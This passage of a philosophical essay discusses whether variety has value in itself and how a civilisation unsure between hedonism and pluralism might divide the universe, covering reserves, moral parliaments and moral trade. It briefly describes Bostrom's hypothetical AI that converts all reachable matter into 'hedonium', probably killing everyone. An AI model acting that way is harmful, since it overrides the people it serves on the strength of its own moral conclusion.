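The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that some people lose welfare for the sake of variety and nobody gains any. In the three-person example, moving from Homogeneity to Variety lowers one person's welfare by 2 and another's by 1, and raises no one's.

MacAskill's first reply is that the value of variety concerns the pattern of lives in a world, not benefits to individuals. A strict form of Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effect on people's welfare, so someone who accepts one of these other values cannot use Thornley's principle against variety. But many people accept the total view because they think nothing matters unless it matters to someone.

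MacAskill's second reply returns to the long, varied life. A person who chooses many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment leaves some parts of her life worse than they could have been. This is no objection to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. He thinks we should look at all lives together in the same way if the boundaries between people are not morally important, as many utilitarians believe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody experiences a whole world the way a person experiences her own life. MacAskill says he would not want to rely too heavily on the idea that we are all parts of one collective person.

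Another critic illustrates the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal, while in the other world both have the meal. The experiences are all equally good, so neither person has reason to prefer either world. The critic thinks anyone who prefers the first world must be imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast. He calls this spectator a "reified referent", something that language makes seem real although it does not exist.

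This may explain why some people like Variety, but it also threatens the total view, because nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. The critic admits that this puzzles him. He answers that adding up welfare only counts what people actually feel, whereas preferring variety adds a judgment of its own. But choosing addition as the right way to combine experiences is also a judgment, and no individual's experience settles it. The sealed rooms show that the value of variety is not a benefit to anyone, which MacAskill already accepts, but they leave open whether all value must be a benefit to someone.

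A related worry is that the theory could favour inequality. If a billion people already have similar, fairly good lives, it might be better to spend extra resources on giving one person a completely new kind of life than to share them out. MacAskill agrees that this can happen but denies that inequality is ever good in itself, because a person's level of welfare is not part of a type. Making one person richer adds variety only if it changes what her life is like.

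### When more suffering adds almost nothing

The theory is much harder to apply to suffering. MacAskill imagines Diverse Hell, where a vast number of people each suffer a different torture, and Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is worse, which fits Baum and Owe's tentative view about varied pain. If so, repeated suffering should count for less, just as repeated joy does.

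He also prefers to treat suffering this way because the theory would otherwise have the same kinds of problem it was meant to avoid. If suffering counted in full and without limit while happiness had a ceiling, even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any certain good. Enough lives just below the level worth living could also outweigh any amount of bliss.

But if the disvalue of suffering also has a ceiling, additional suffering eventually makes a world almost no worse. If x units of one kind of agony reduce the value of a world by 50x/(50 + x), the first 10,000 units reduce it by about 49.75, and the next 10,000 reduce it by only about 0.12 more. A single new pleasure with a welfare of 0.2 adds about 0.20. Doubling the agony to create one mild new pleasure would therefore make the world better, although each additional victim would suffer as much as the earlier ones.

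MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his theory. He replies that any theory that limits how bad the world can get has similar results if we maximise expected value. If you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, such a theory could imply that you should accept a plan that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. He also suggests setting the limit so high that extra suffering would count for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. This makes the problem less likely to arise, but the verdict is no better when it does.

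In his replies to readers, he offers a version with many types of happiness but only one type of suffering, so that varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones. This would not solve the problem that extra suffering counts for less and less, because all suffering would then count towards a single total that still levels off. He could also make the worst possible world further below zero than the best one is above it. Some amounts of suffering would then be too bad for any number of wonderful lives to make up for, and he isn't sure whether that is a fault.

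### Who decides which lives are similar

The theory cannot rank worlds until someone decides how similar different experiences are. Suppose a civilisation has to choose between two futures. The first has 50 units of welfare from composing music and 50 from mathematical discovery, while the second has 60 from composing and 30 from exploring the sea. Each type with x units of welfare contributes 50x/(50 + x), as before.

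| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Music and mathematics are different types | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Music and mathematics are the same type | 33.3 | 46.0 |

Whether the first future is better depends entirely on whether composing music and discovering mathematics are the same kind of experience. MacAskill leaves open whether any facts about similarity could settle questions like this. By default, he treats types and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want".

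*Optimization and its Discontents*, Cosmos Institute's essay responding to his draft, takes this as evidence that the whole approach is mistaken. The institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, objects to the idea that a theorist could work out the best future in advance, citing Karl Popper's point that we cannot predict today what we will learn only tomorrow. In its view, people discover what is worth caring about by trying different ways of life, which John Stuart Mill called experiments in living, and by arguing about the results. People therefore need variety to find out what is valuable, and the institute thinks it is a mistake to treat variety as an end in itself.

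This is a good reason not to fix the map now. MacAskill could accept it and say that future people should keep redrawing the map as they learn which experiences are possible and how much they differ. He could also point out that the institute's argument supports variety only while people are still learning. Once a society has found very good ways to live, further experiments may teach it little, and the argument gives it less and less reason to keep slightly worse ones. The institute would probably answer that no society could know it had reached that point. MacAskill's own argument would support variety even after the learning ended, provided that he can say which differences between lives are worth having.

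## One galaxy kept for humanity: dividing the future under moral uncertainty

A civilisation might have to decide what to build before it knows whether pleasure is the only good or variety matters in itself. It could then divide the universe between the rival answers. Nick Bostrom suggests such a division in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and criticises in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014).

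Bostrom imagines an AI built to do whatever is morally right. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything it could reach into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, because running human minds is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests converting almost everything but keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for people and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, and human civilisations could last for billions of years in the one set aside.

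He says he would be inclined to prefer this. That preference means he would not always do what is morally right, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight. Pearce's island of inhabited space, surrounded by hedonium, is a similar compromise.

In Bostrom's story hedonism is true, and the reserve is a concession to human interests. But the same division might appeal to someone who faces moral uncertainty, meaning that she is unsure which moral theory is true rather than unsure of the facts. She could create hedonium in case hedonism is true and still keep the reserve in case it is false.

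### Why the reserve looks cheap

A total hedonist thinks that twice as much hedonium is twice as good, so if she gives up one galaxy in a hundred billion, she loses a hundred-billionth of what she wants. People who mainly want humanity to flourish may value a second galaxy much less than the first, because for them value grows ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Keeping one galaxy for humanity and using the rest for hedonium can therefore give each side almost everything it wants.

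In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote some of Forethought's essays on the long-term future with MacAskill, describes the extreme case of someone who would be satisfied if her own part of the universe went as she wished and nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds might need fewer resources than people, think faster, multiply quickly and perhaps feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that gain far more than we do from the same resources. If we tried only to maximise welfare, we might have to give them everything.

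Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. To a total utilitarian, the mixed policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it might still be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. They therefore think it is worth raising the chance of the mixed policy even if that lowers the chance of both extremes. The mixed policy protects against moral error, respects people's different moral views and might avoid a conflict.

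### Working out the size of the reserve

Suppose a civilisation keeps a share p of its resources for rich and varied lives and turns the rest into hedonium. A hedonist can score the result by hedonium's share, 1 − p. A pluralist whose values saturate might score it as

p / (p + 0.001).

Under this formula, 0.1 per cent of the resources gives her half of what she could want, and 1 per cent gives her 91 per cent.

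If the two views are equally likely, the civilisation can choose the p that makes the sum of the scores as large as possible. Each addition to the reserve costs the hedonist the same amount but benefits the pluralist less and less. The sum is greatest where the next addition would cost the hedonist exactly what it gained the pluralist. This happens when

0.001 / (p + 0.001)² = 1,

which gives p = √0.001 − 0.001, or about 3.1 per cent. The hedonist's score is then 96.9 per cent and the pluralist's 96.8 per cent. If the civilisation had bet everything on one view, it would have had an even chance of getting almost nothing.

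Three per cent of a hundred billion galaxies is three billion, so Bostrom's reserve of one galaxy would be much too small for this pluralist. With only the Milky Way, she would get about a hundred-millionth of what she could want. One galaxy is enough only for someone whose values saturate within a galaxy. If a hundredth of the Milky Way gave such a person half of the maximum value, the whole of it would give her 99 per cent. The same calculation would still set aside about 30,000 galaxies for her, because the hedonist would lose so little by giving them up.

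The best reserve also depends on how likely the civilisation thinks each view is and how much is at stake on each. Being ten times as confident in hedonism has the same effect as thinking that hedonium matters ten times as much, so the table combines likelihood and stakes into a single weight. It uses the pluralist who is half satisfied with a thousandth of the resources.

| Weight of hedonism compared with pluralism | Best reserve | Hedonist's score | Pluralist's score |
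|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.9% | 90% | 99% |
| Equal | 3.1% | 97% | 97% |
| 10 times | 0.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 99.8% | 68% |
| 1,000 times | None | 100% | 0% |

Hedonism can have ten times the weight of pluralism without the pluralist losing much. But at a thousand times the weight, no galaxy is kept for humanity, because the pluralist's weighted gain from even the first one would be smaller than the hedonist's weighted loss.

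### When the two sides cannot both be satisfied

The division works badly if the pluralist's values are linear too, so that she thinks two galaxies of varied lives are twice as good as one. If a share p of the galaxies goes to varied lives, she scores the future at p and the hedonist scores it at 1 − p, so the two scores add up to 1. If the views are equally likely and equally important, no division is better than any other. If one view is even slightly more likely, it should get everything under this calculation.

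Whether pluralists' values saturate therefore matters more than the exact numbers. Someone who wants human beings to survive and live well could plausibly be content with a galaxy. It is much less clear that a galaxy could satisfy someone who values variety in itself. On the version of the Saturation View that MacAskill prefers, getting halfway to the ceiling on 10²⁴ types of experience, at 10³⁶ copies of each, would take 10⁶⁰ experiences. If each of the hundred billion galaxies held as many people as the earlier estimate for our galaxy and its surroundings, there would be only 3 × 10⁵⁰ people. A civilisation that kept adding new types would therefore still be far below the ceiling after using everything it could reach. The value it achieved would rise almost in proportion to the resources it used, so a reserve of three per cent would give it not much more than three per cent of what it could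 have achieved.

A pluralist's values could also be nearly linear because of a large background population, which Tarsney and Thomas found has this effect on many theories. Suppose beings we will never meet have already used as many resources as we could reach to create the varied lives the pluralist values. If their lives count towards the same ceiling, a reserve of three per cent would achieve only about six per cent of the improvement still open to us, instead of 97 per cent. So a small reserve achieves most of the improvement only if she ignores distant lives when judging how much more to create.

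A linear pluralist might do better by agreeing with a hedonist on what to build than by dividing the galaxies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes hybrid goods, which use the same resources to satisfy two views at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who were very blissful and very wise. In the earlier example, minimal bliss yielded 1.01 per unit of resources and rich lives yielded 1.00, so filling the universe with rich lives would give the hedonist 99 per cent of what she wanted and the linear pluralist everything. If minimal bliss were a thousand times as efficient as rich lives, the same future would give the hedonist 0.1 per cent.

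Forethought doubts that hybrids will usually work between linear views, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. Views that seem close may even have less to offer each other than views that are far apart. Two people who value the worship of different gods can't build a temple that satisfies both, but either of them might reach a good agreement with an environmentalist. Carlsmith's factions that want slightly different kinds of hedonium would have the same difficulty.

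The division also fails if the pluralist thinks that hedonium is bad rather than worthless. Suppose she gives a universe full of it a score of −1. If the views are equally likely, each galaxy of hedonium adds as much on one view as it takes away on the other, so it is best to reserve the whole universe for humanity. If she gives it −0.5, the best reserve is about 4.4 per cent, but her total score is only about 0.5, because 95 per cent of the universe consists of something she dislikes.

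Hedonists could object to the reserve for a similar reason. Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that every being capable of feeling has more suffering than pleasure in its life, even those who believe they are happy. If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, the best universe would then contain no such beings, and setting aside a galaxy for people would make it worse.

### Fractions or lives

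Häggström has a more basic objection to Bostrom's compromise. Bostrom describes the result as nearly as good "in fractional terms", but Häggström points out that reserving the Milky Way for humanity affects only the Milky Way. The choice there might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. If hedonism is true, he thinks, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every wrong ever done on Earth put together. Bliss in a hundred billion other galaxies would not excuse it, just as a murderer can't defend himself by pointing out that over seven billion people are still alive.

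Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and admits that he might be seduced by the argument from fractions. But he objects to the claim that someone who chooses the reserve gives morality great weight.

The objection raises the question of how someone unsure about hedonism should compare the two views. The calculation above gave the best possible future a score of about 1 on each view, which made a hundred-billionth of the hedonist's universe look trivial. If we count lives instead, that one galaxy contains 10⁴⁵ of them.

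The usual method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, you multiply how good it would be on each theory by how likely you think that theory is, add these up, and then choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means how strongly a theory supports an option. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, prefer it to the main alternative, which is to follow the theory you find most likely.

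Someone who follows her favourite theory, the one she finds most likely, may do something she is 90 per cent sure is much worse than an alternative. This can happen if she gives that theory only a 10 per cent chance of being true and all the others disagree with it. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she is 40 per cent confident in hedonism and 60 per cent confident in pluralism. If she treats pluralism as one theory, she should fill the universe with varied lives. If she divides it into three versions with 20 per cent each, hedonism becomes her favourite and she should fill the universe with hedonium.

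Maximising expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale across moral theories. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations, one of 4 people with an average welfare of 50 (200 in total) and one of 16 people with an average of 25 (400 in total). If the total and average views are equally likely, the larger population seems better, because it gains 200 on the total view and loses only 25 on the average view. But the average view does not fix the size of its units. If we multiply all its values by a million, it still ranks every world in the same order, but the loss becomes 25 million.

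Greaves and Ord describe several ways to set the scale.

- Use something the theories agree about. The total view and a view that counts only people who already exist can agree on the value of improving an existing person's life. They then disagree about who else counts.
- Use the structure of each theory. For example, set the distance between the best and worst options to be the same on every theory, or make the values equally spread out.
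- Hold that each theory already includes a claim about how much is at stake. On this approach there are many versions of hedonism, and you could be 20 per cent confident in one that treats pleasure as twice as important as another version does.

Scoring both views from 0 to 1 is an example of the structural approach. Setting the scale by what the views agree on gives a very different result. Suppose hedonists and pluralists agree that each of the 10²⁴ lives in Häggström's Milky Way is worth 1 unit, and hedonists value the 10⁴⁵ blissful minds at 1 unit or more each. Keeping the reserve then gains 10²⁴ units on pluralism and loses about 10⁴⁵ on hedonism, so it has the higher expected value only for someone who thinks pluralism is at least 10²¹ times as likely as hedonism.

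### Theories with vast stakes

Greaves and Ord show that this happens systematically when a choice affects enough people. As the population grows, the amount at stake stops growing under the average view and under theories on which the value of extra people levels off, but it grows without limit under the total view. If the scale stays fixed, a large enough population therefore makes the total view determine the choice, however unlikely you think that view is.

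Greaves and Ord estimate how large the effect might be for settling space. In their example, present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to found colonies on 100,000 planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and lives half as good. On the total view, the benefit is 100 million times the loss to the people who make the sacrifice. Someone who thinks the total view has more than a 1 in 100 million chance of being true, and otherwise counts only existing people, should therefore choose the colonies. Greaves and Ord think confidence in the total view, or a close relative of it, should probably be at least one per cent.

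The same reasoning threatens the reserve, but it doesn't always favour hedonium, because linear pluralism has vast stakes too. Someone with some confidence in hedonism, some in linear pluralism and a lot in saturating pluralism would ignore the saturating version. Whichever linear view had more expected value per galaxy would get everything, unless the two were exactly tied.

Some people take results like this as proof that the method is wrong. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny chance that burning cats is enormously good should not decide what anyone does. They compare such cases with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises you any reward you name in return for your wallet. However unlikely he is to deliver, a big enough reward seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. But people also insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen, which seems sensible.

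Greaves and Ord think choices about settling space are more like insurance, partly because the total view is not absurdly unlikely and overrules only mild preferences. Choosing hedonium is harder to classify. It resembles insurance in that many people would give hedonism a probability well above one in a million. But converting every galaxy, including our own, would overrule very strong preferences, which makes the choice closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Ord find it more reasonable to reject the method in that case than in their realistic ones.

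### A parliament of theories

Bostrom has also proposed the moral parliament, a method that doesn't need a common scale. You imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. If a simple majority decided everything, hedonists with 51 per cent of the seats could take the whole universe. In Bostrom's version, the delegates therefore negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the majority a reason to make a deal.

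Suppose hedonists have 60 per cent of the seats and saturating pluralists 40 per cent. Without a deal, each side's chance of winning the whole universe equals its share of the seats, so the hedonists' average score is 0.6 and the pluralists' about 0.4. A standard method from the mathematician John Nash predicts the bargain by multiplying the two sides' gains from a deal and choosing the division that makes the product largest. Here that division is a reserve of about 2.5 per cent, which raises the hedonists' score from 0.6 to 0.975 and the pluralists' from 0.4 to 0.96.

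If we decided that pleasure mattered a thousand times as much, the hedonists' gains would all be a thousand times larger, but the same division would still give the largest product, so raising the stakes can't make the reserve disappear. The next table compares the methods for someone who is 60 per cent confident in hedonism and 40 per cent confident in pluralism.

| Method | Reserve if pluralism saturates | Reserve if pluralism is linear |
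|---|---|---|
| Follow the more likely theory | None | None |
| Expected choiceworthiness, both views scored from 0 to 1 | 2.5% | None |
| Expected choiceworthiness, a thousand times as much at stake on hedonism | None | None |
| Bargaining, with a lottery if there is no deal | 2.5% | 40% |

Bargaining is the only one of these methods that protects a linear pluralist. But it gives her the same amount she would expect from the lottery, so the only thing either side gains from a deal is certainty.

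The bargaining method also has a weakness, because its result depends on what would happen without a deal. The lottery is hypothetical, and if failure to agree instead gave each theory its share of the resources, the saturating pluralists would start with 40 per cent of the universe. Reducing their reserve to 2.5 per cent would lower their score by only about four percentage points and raise the hedonists' by more than 37, but the pluralists' delegates would have no reason to agree without getting something in return. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, notes that people who disagree can compare an agreement with what they would do without it, whereas someone unsure which theory is true has nothing to compare it with. A defender of the parliament therefore has to choose what would happen without a deal, and that choice can change the reserve from 2.5 to 40 per cent.

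### Moral trade between people who disagree

Ord examines trades that people can make because their moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty but not about animals. She agrees to give one per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better as a result.

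Groups that disagree about the future could make similar agreements. Forethought describes a society where most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other galaxies they can reach, both get close to the best future they can imagine. The utilitarians could offer something in return, because they may be indifferent to things the majority may care about more, such as nearby galaxies, planets where biological people can live, or having resources soon.

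Ord suggests that two sides who can't agree on a single plan could toss a coin, or one could compensate the other. He describes two people with an afternoon to spend on their favourite projects. Each would rather work alone than help with the other's project, but both might prefer a coin toss that puts them both on the winner's project. People with linear views could use the same solution if working together were more efficient. Suppose settling space takes so many resources that two rival fleets would each reach 30 per cent of the galaxies, while one joint fleet would reach them all. A coin toss for all the galaxies is worth 50 per cent on average to each side, so both should prefer it to competing. Dividing the joint fleet's galaxies equally would be worth the same on average and carry less risk.

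Trust is the main obstacle. According to Ord, each side has to know that the other will keep its promise and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was already about to give up meat. Promise-keeping is a particular problem for consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation would not suffer.

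Once the utilitarians had filled all the other galaxies, the Milky Way reserve would be the last place where they could make more hedonium, and the people living there would have nothing left to offer them. The utilitarians would then think it right to convert the reserve too. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI could write contracts that nobody could break. Without something like that, the people in the reserve would need to keep enough power to defend one galaxy against the resources of a hundred billion others.

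Trade also makes threats possible. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Even if he gives in, he would probably prefer a world without Alice. Similarly, someone could threaten to fill a few galaxies with suffering unless the hedonists handed over the rest.

Even a few carried-out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Suppose carrying out threats uses one per cent of all resources, and each unit spent on suffering does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The threats then do 100 units of harm, while the other 99 per cent of resources produces only 99 units of value. Forethought also worries that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. It concludes that preventing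 threats would be worth a lot of effort, but isn't sure that everyone would accept laws against them or that such laws would last.

### Whether the liking for variety is only a hedge

Moral uncertainty may also explain why people prefer a varied future. If you don't know which life is best, filling the universe with copies of one life looks reckless. Someone uneasy about a uniform future may only be reluctant to bet everything on one answer, in which case her unease is no evidence that variety is good in itself.

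MacAskill doubts that hedging fully explains the preference. He specifies how good every life is in his comparison of Variety and Homogeneity, so readers have nothing to hedge against. But they may be unable to put aside their ordinary doubts, as the experience machine experiments suggest.

Hedging also doesn't favour variety as reliably as the explanation assumes. Suppose only one of ten candidates for the best kind of life has any value, and each is equally likely to be that one. Using all the resources to make copies of one candidate gives a one in ten chance of the best possible future, while dividing them equally guarantees a tenth of that future's value. The expected value is the same. If one candidate's chance is 11 per cent, giving it everything maximises expected value. So if value is linear, hedging appeals only to someone willing to give up some expected value to avoid the risk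 of total failure.

Hedging also produces a different kind of variety. Someone who hedges between hedonism and pluralism might devote 97 per cent of resources to hedonium and reserve three per cent for what pluralists value. Someone who hedges between ten theories might build ten enormous monocultures. Neither result would satisfy someone who values variety as MacAskill does.

We could separate the explanations by asking people what they would want if they knew exactly how good every kind of life was. Anyone who was only hedging should then choose copies of the best one. The intuitions that MacAskill, Baum and Owe report suggest that some people would still choose variety. But philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions here, and it would be useful to know how many other people share them.

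### Waiting before dividing

A civilisation could also postpone the division while it tries to find out which theory is true. MacAskill has called a long period of this kind the long reflection. The value of such a period depends on how well a compromise would work.

Suppose hedonism and pluralism are equally likely, and each scores futures from 0 to 1. If pluralism saturates, dividing the universe immediately achieves about 97 per cent of the maximum on average. Learning the truth first would raise this to 100 per cent, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster in the meantime was below about three per cent. If pluralism is linear, dividing immediately achieves only 50 per cent, so waiting would be worth even a fairly large risk.

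These figures assume that the civilisation would learn the truth. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, it should accept a risk of no more than about 0.3 per cent in the saturating case and about nine per cent in the linear one.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would produce agreement. People may agree as much as they do today because they have not thought for very long, just as two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If there are moral facts, they may seem so strange that people who discover them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach exactly the same view, for example about which experiences contain the most pleasure.

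A civilisation might lose few resources by waiting. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, but if it removed one in a billion each year, a civilisation that deliberated for a million years would lose only a tenth of one per cent of them. The greater danger is that it would lose the chance to choose. A war could destroy it, a small group could seize power, or competing groups could settle the galaxies before anyone had decided how to use them.

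The compromise of keeping one galaxy for humanity might also become harder to reach. Forethought points out that if people bargained now, many might be satisfied with goods that they soon have enough of. Once they are extremely rich, their only unmet wants may be for things they could always use more of, such as galaxies. Someone who would accept the Milky Way today might refuse it in a thousand years. But an early bargain would favour whoever happened to be powerful at the time.

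The same question of timing comes up in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where contributors disagree about when to pause AI development. One wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to give people time to improve AI systems' moral reasoning before relying on it. Another would rather have an international pause in two years than one now, because AI could help with the thinking by then, and guesses that this might make the pause ten times as useful.

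A civilisation could instead decide in stages, agreeing early to keep the Milky Way for people and leaving the other galaxies empty while it thinks about what to do with them. Empty galaxies can later become hedonium, varied societies or something nobody has yet imagined. Once they are full of conscious minds, changing the plan would mean destroying those minds or persuading them to change. But leaving the galaxies empty requires every group that could reach them to agree, and anyone who secretly launched the first probes could take them all.
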